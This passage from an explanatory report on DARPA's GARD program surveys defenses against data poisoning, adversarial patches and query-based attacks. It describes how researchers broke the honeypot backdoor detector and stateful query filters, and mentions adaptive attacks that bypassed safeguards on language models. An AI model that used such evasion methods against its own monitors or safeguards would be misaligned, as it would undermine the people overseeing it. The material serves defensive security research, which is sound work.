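The other two baselines, a random filter and a perfect filter, are for comparison. The random filter removes examples at random, so a real filter that does no better is not detecting the poison in any useful way. The perfect filter removes exactly the poisoned examples, using information that no real defender would have, to show how well a model could do if filtering worked flawlessly.

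Armory's poisoning guide gives no success rates. The project keeps its results for traffic signs, spoken commands and other data in separate files, which are listed on uithub. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar backdoor attack on spoken commands had a 99.75% success rate against an undefended model at 10% poisoning, and 0.25% after the researchers applied their own filter. These figures are the researchers' own results, not an Armory baseline.

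A filter can also remove unusual but genuine examples, such as a stop sign covered in snow, so GARD's poisoning group developed two fairness metrics. A separate model first divides each class into typical and unusual examples. Filter bias is the difference in the share of each group that the filter removes, and model bias is the difference in the trained model's accuracy on each group. If a filter removes 2% of typical stop signs and 30% of unusual ones, the filter bias is 0.28.

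These metrics depend on how the separate model divides unusual examples from the rest. Armory's documentation calls this division "one possible concept of majority/minority," and the division may not match the groups people care about, such as speakers with a particular accent.

Another metric, filter perplexity, checks whether the clean examples that a filter wrongly removes come disproportionately from a few classes. Let p be each class's share of the wrongly removed examples and q its share of all clean data. The documentation gives the formula as

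perplexity = exp(Σ p log(p / q))

and says that scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the two distributions are identical. But this formula can never give a value below 1. It is probably missing a minus sign before the sum. With the sign added, a filter whose mistakes all fell on one type of sign that made up 2% of the clean data would score 0.02.

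## What GARD teams reported about their defenses under stronger attacks

Compression was a weak baseline for the GARD teams to beat. The main public evidence of how much they improved on it comes from papers by GARD-funded researchers. No public report seems to show GARD's own evaluators attacking a named team's defense. The closest example is a Google researcher's attack on a defense called the honeypot.

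### The honeypot defense

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which GARD partly funded, Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted backdoors in their own models. For each label, they chose a small pattern of squares and trained the model to give that label to any image containing the pattern. An attacker who searches for the easiest way to change the model's answer should then find one of these backdoors. The resulting adversarial example produces activations inside the network much like those the pattern produces. The defender records the pattern's typical activations in advance and rejects any input whose activations match them too closely.

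The team tested the detector against six standard attacks on models for handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of normal images, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial ones in every test. The planted patterns lowered the models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The team also tried attacks designed to get around the defense. For example, they removed the backdoors from a copy of the model and computed adversarial examples on the copy. At most 6.7% of these fooled the protected model.

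After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google offered to test the honeypot defense. Google helped build GARD's evaluation tools, but neither side described this as a GARD evaluation. Carlini (2020) reported in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that the detector caught none of the new adversarial examples, even at a setting that rejected 10% of normal images. The attack stayed within the original limit on pixel changes and took two and a half hours from his first look at the code.

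Carlini's first attempt balanced fooling the classifier against avoiding the detector, using the same formula that Shan and colleagues had used in their own adaptive attack. This attempt alone made the detector slightly worse than random guessing, and Carlini could not explain why the attack by Shan and colleagues had failed.

In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues described Carlini's attacks and agreed that the attacks broke the basic defense. They proposed a repair in which the detector checks a random 5% of the neurons and keeps changing the selection. For an attacker who knew the planted patterns, this cut the success rate on handwritten digits from nearly 90% to 40%.

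The repair doesn't seem to have lasted. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked a version of the defense that they described as including the random choice of neurons. Earlier attackers had often wasted their limited pixel changes, for example by fooling the detector more thoroughly than necessary while the classifier still gave the right answer, so the team's attack targeted whichever of the two it had not yet fooled. On small photographs, where the honeypot's creators had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, it succeeded every time when the detector's false alarm rate was set to 5%, and 93% of the time when it was set to 50%. The creators confirmed that the images got past their detector. The same method also defeated three other detection defenses.

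### Finding the patch and covering it

Two other GARD-funded teams protected models from patches by locating the patch and painting over it. This doesn't change the model, so a developer could add such a defense to an existing system.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a small network to mark which pixels belong to a patch. They first trained it on 55,000 attacked images, then attacked the network itself and trained it on the results. A final step fills gaps in the marked area. If the patch is a square of known size, this step checks every possible position and blacks out each square that nearly matches the marked pixels. The blacked-out squares are guaranteed to cover the whole patch unless an attack pushes the network's errors above a set fraction of the patch's area. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the network could get 1,000 pixels wrong on a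 patch of 100 by 100.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, also marked patches pixel by pixel. They assumed no particular patch shape, widened the marked area by a few pixels, and filled it with the average pixel value of the dataset. They first trained the marking network on patches aimed only at the main model. Once it could find most of those, they switched to patches aimed at both networks and recomputed them at every training step. They found that the marking network learned to spot these patches too.

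Both marking networks end with a yes-or-no decision on each pixel, which blocks the gradients an attacker needs. To get around this in their adaptive attacks, both teams used a smoother substitute for that step, as Armory does. In their standard attacks, the attacker ignored the defense.

The results below are for masked PGD patches. The two teams calculated mAP differently, so their mAP figures are not comparable with each other. The last column applies DARPA's formula to the adaptive results.

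| Defense | Test and patch size | No attack, with defense | Attack, no defense | Standard attack, with defense | Adaptive attack, with defense | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Objects in everyday photographs, 100×100 pixels | 0.490 mAP | 0.144 | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.86 |
| Segment and Complete | Objects in overhead images, 100×100 pixels | 0.272 mAP | 0.053 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.77 |
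| PatchZero | ImageNet photographs, 2% of the image | 81% correct | 14% | 76% | 55% | 0.61 |
| PatchZero | Aerial scenes of 45 types, 9% of the image | 93% correct | 3% | 88% | 81% | 0.87 |
| PatchZero | Objects in everyday photographs, 120×120 pixels | 0.484 mAP | 0.065 | 0.415 | 0.351 | 0.67 |
| PatchZero | Actions in video, 10% of the frame | 95% correct | 4% | Not reported | 83% | 0.87 |

If the evaluators had measured these numbers, four of the six would have passed DARPA's Phase 2 target of 0.7 for the DFOM, and none would have reached the Phase 3 target of 0.95. The numbers are still far better than any that compression achieved against patches in Armory's tests. Neither defense lowered accuracy much on unattacked images, whereas adversarial training lowered it from 93% to 84% on the aerial scenes.

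On the same data, Segment and Complete's DIBD more than tripled under an adaptive attack, even though the defense did slightly worse, because the JPEG compression baseline did much worse. On overhead images, for which Liu and colleagues used Armory's own detector, compression raised mAP under a standard attack from 0.053 to 0.159. Against that baseline, Segment and Complete had a DIBD of 1.7, short of the Phase 2 target of 2. Under the adaptive attack, mAP with compression was only 0.083, and the DIBD rose to 5.6, well above even the Phase 3 target of 3.

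The choice of baseline matters as much. On aerial scenes, PatchZero's result under adaptive attack gives a DIBD of about 71 when the baseline is compression, but only 1.1 when the baseline is adversarial training. The lower figure would have missed the Phase 1 target.

Armory's documentation does not make clear whether the evaluators' patches on overhead images took compression into account, but these compression figures also suggest that they did. The evaluators' score with compression, 0.092, is much closer to Liu and colleagues' adaptive figure than to their standard one.

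Liu and colleagues also tested their defense on printed patches, using 138 photographs from APRICOT. It cut the number of photographs in which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). These patches were fixed and had not been designed to defeat the defense. On DAPRICOT, a patch attack cut an undefended detector's mAP from 0.273 to zero, and PatchZero kept it at 0.207. Xu and colleagues had trained that version of PatchZero only on square patches, but it also worked on diamonds and octagons.

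Defenses like these depend on patches looking out of place. GARD's rules helped them by letting attackers use any pixel values, which leads most attackers to produce garish patches. An attacker who knew about the defense might choose a fainter patch. Segment and Complete became less effective as patches grew fainter, though it remained better than no defense. PatchZero could miss a patch whose texture resembled the background.

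*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) studied attacks that people can't see, using a setup modeled on Eval 7. The researchers placed the patches inside the CARLA simulator, so its lighting and materials affected them, whereas GARD had added its patches to finished images. The published GARD data lacked some information needed for this, so the researchers had to rebuild every scene.

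Another approach is to compare several sensors. In Armory's test on combined radar and optical images, an intact second image had not helped. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) likewise found that standard models with several inputs are vulnerable when an attacker controls just one. The researchers trained the part of the model that combines the inputs to use the consistency between them, and they report that this improves robustness without reducing accuracy on clean data. All their tests had three inputs, so two that agree can be used to identify the false one. This doesn't work with only two inputs, as in Armory's tests, because a disagreement doesn't show which is false.

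### Why a team's own attack may be too weak

In both patch papers, the team that built the defense also designed the adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues called their attack the strongest they had found. Xu and colleagues believed it was weaker than their own because it used a cruder substitute for the yes-or-no decision, but they couldn't check because Liu's team had not yet released its code. Segment and Complete lost only about 0.01 mAP when the attacker adapted, which could mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak.

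The main tests of Segment and Complete used only patch sizes that were on the defense's list of sizes to look for. A real attacker could use a size that isn't on the list.

PatchZero's tests have gaps too. Xu and colleagues trained the marking network against the same kind of adaptive attack that they later used for testing, so an attacker with a different method might do better. On ImageNet, they also used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size and is usually stronger. The adaptive version left accuracy at 70%, compared with 55% for ordinary PGD, but AutoPGD could change each pixel by at most 30% of its full range, while ordinary PGD had no such limit. They give no adaptive result for a third attack, Carlini-Wagner, which produces subtler patches that marking networks trained on the other two attacks detected less reliably.

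The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their creators' own adaptive tests. A failed attack looks the same whether the defense is good or the attack is badly tuned, and a defense's creators have little incentive to keep looking for problems with the attack. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the particular defense.

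Armory, the shared testbed, made it easy to run one attack on many defenses, but someone still had to study each defense and work out how to beat it. This may not take an expert long. Carlini wrote that two and a half hours was fairly typical. GARD's managers knew about the problem, and DARPA noted in 2021 that defenses often fail against "even minor deviations."

Black-box attackers often need thousands of slightly different queries to fool a model. Blacklight, which GARD may or may not have funded, compares each incoming image with earlier ones from any user and rejects near-duplicates. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that none of five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. The team also adapted the attacks, for instance by adding noise to each query or by pausing after every rejection until the system's daily reset. Blacklight detected every noisy attack that would have worked, and the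 pausing attacker would have needed about three years to succeed.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that an attacker can use rejections to learn how different two queries must be to avoid being rejected. Their attacker then made its queries just different enough to be accepted. Success rates against Blacklight and three similar defenses rose to almost 100%. Against the best of them, the rate had been almost zero.

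Defenses have not held up much better since GARD ended. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described a defense accepted at a leading security conference despite a bug in its evaluation code. Changing one line of the code cut the model's accuracy to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to bypass defenses meant to stop people from manipulating language models. In response to these failures, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests language model defenses against attackers who know which defense they face, and identifies the one defense for which this would have taken too many resources.

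Papers can also cite old results after the test conditions have become outdated. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes PatchZero as state of the art, citing Xu and colleagues' own tests on four datasets. Those tests don't show that PatchZero would withstand a new attack in 2025.

### Defenses that come with a proof

With a certified defense, the defender proves that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether the defense was tested against a strong enough attack, though attacks beyond those limits may still succeed.

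PatchCleanser, one of the defenses that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. The system tries the masks in pairs. If the model gives the right answer for an image under every possible pair, no patch of the assumed size can succeed on that image, whatever is printed on it. When the first mask hides the patch, the answer is right and stays right whatever the second mask covers. When the first mask misses the patch and the answer is wrong, adding a mask that hides the patch changes the answer, so the system rejects the first answer.

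PatchCleanser's proof requires the defender to know the largest patch to expect, and according to Xu and colleagues its guarantees weaken as patches get larger. The method is also slow because it tries so many masks. It took 758 minutes to process 50,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 12 for PatchZero and 8 for the undefended model.

Certified defenses often lose accuracy on unattacked images too. PatchGuard, for example, restricts each part of the network to a small area of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few parts. It classified 60% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 82% for the undefended model. PatchCleanser, however, lost only about one percentage point.

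Under a standard attack with patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser was right 64% of the time and PatchZero 76%. PatchZero fell to 55% when the attacker adapted to it, and a better attacker might push it lower. Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on PatchCleanser, which they considered hard to adapt to. The 64% measures PatchCleanser's accuracy under one attack, not the share of photographs it is proven to classify correctly under every permitted attack. That share can be lower than the accuracy under any one permitted attack, but never higher.

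A defender can get a similar guarantee against poisoning by dividing the training data among many models and using their most common answer. Suppose there are 100 models and each training example goes to only one of them. A poisoned example can then corrupt at most one model, which narrows the gap between the top two answers by at most two votes. If the right answer wins by 70 votes to 30, no set of 19 poisoned examples can change the result. But each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. An attacker as powerful as the one in Armory's traffic-sign test may also be able to poison more than 19 examples.
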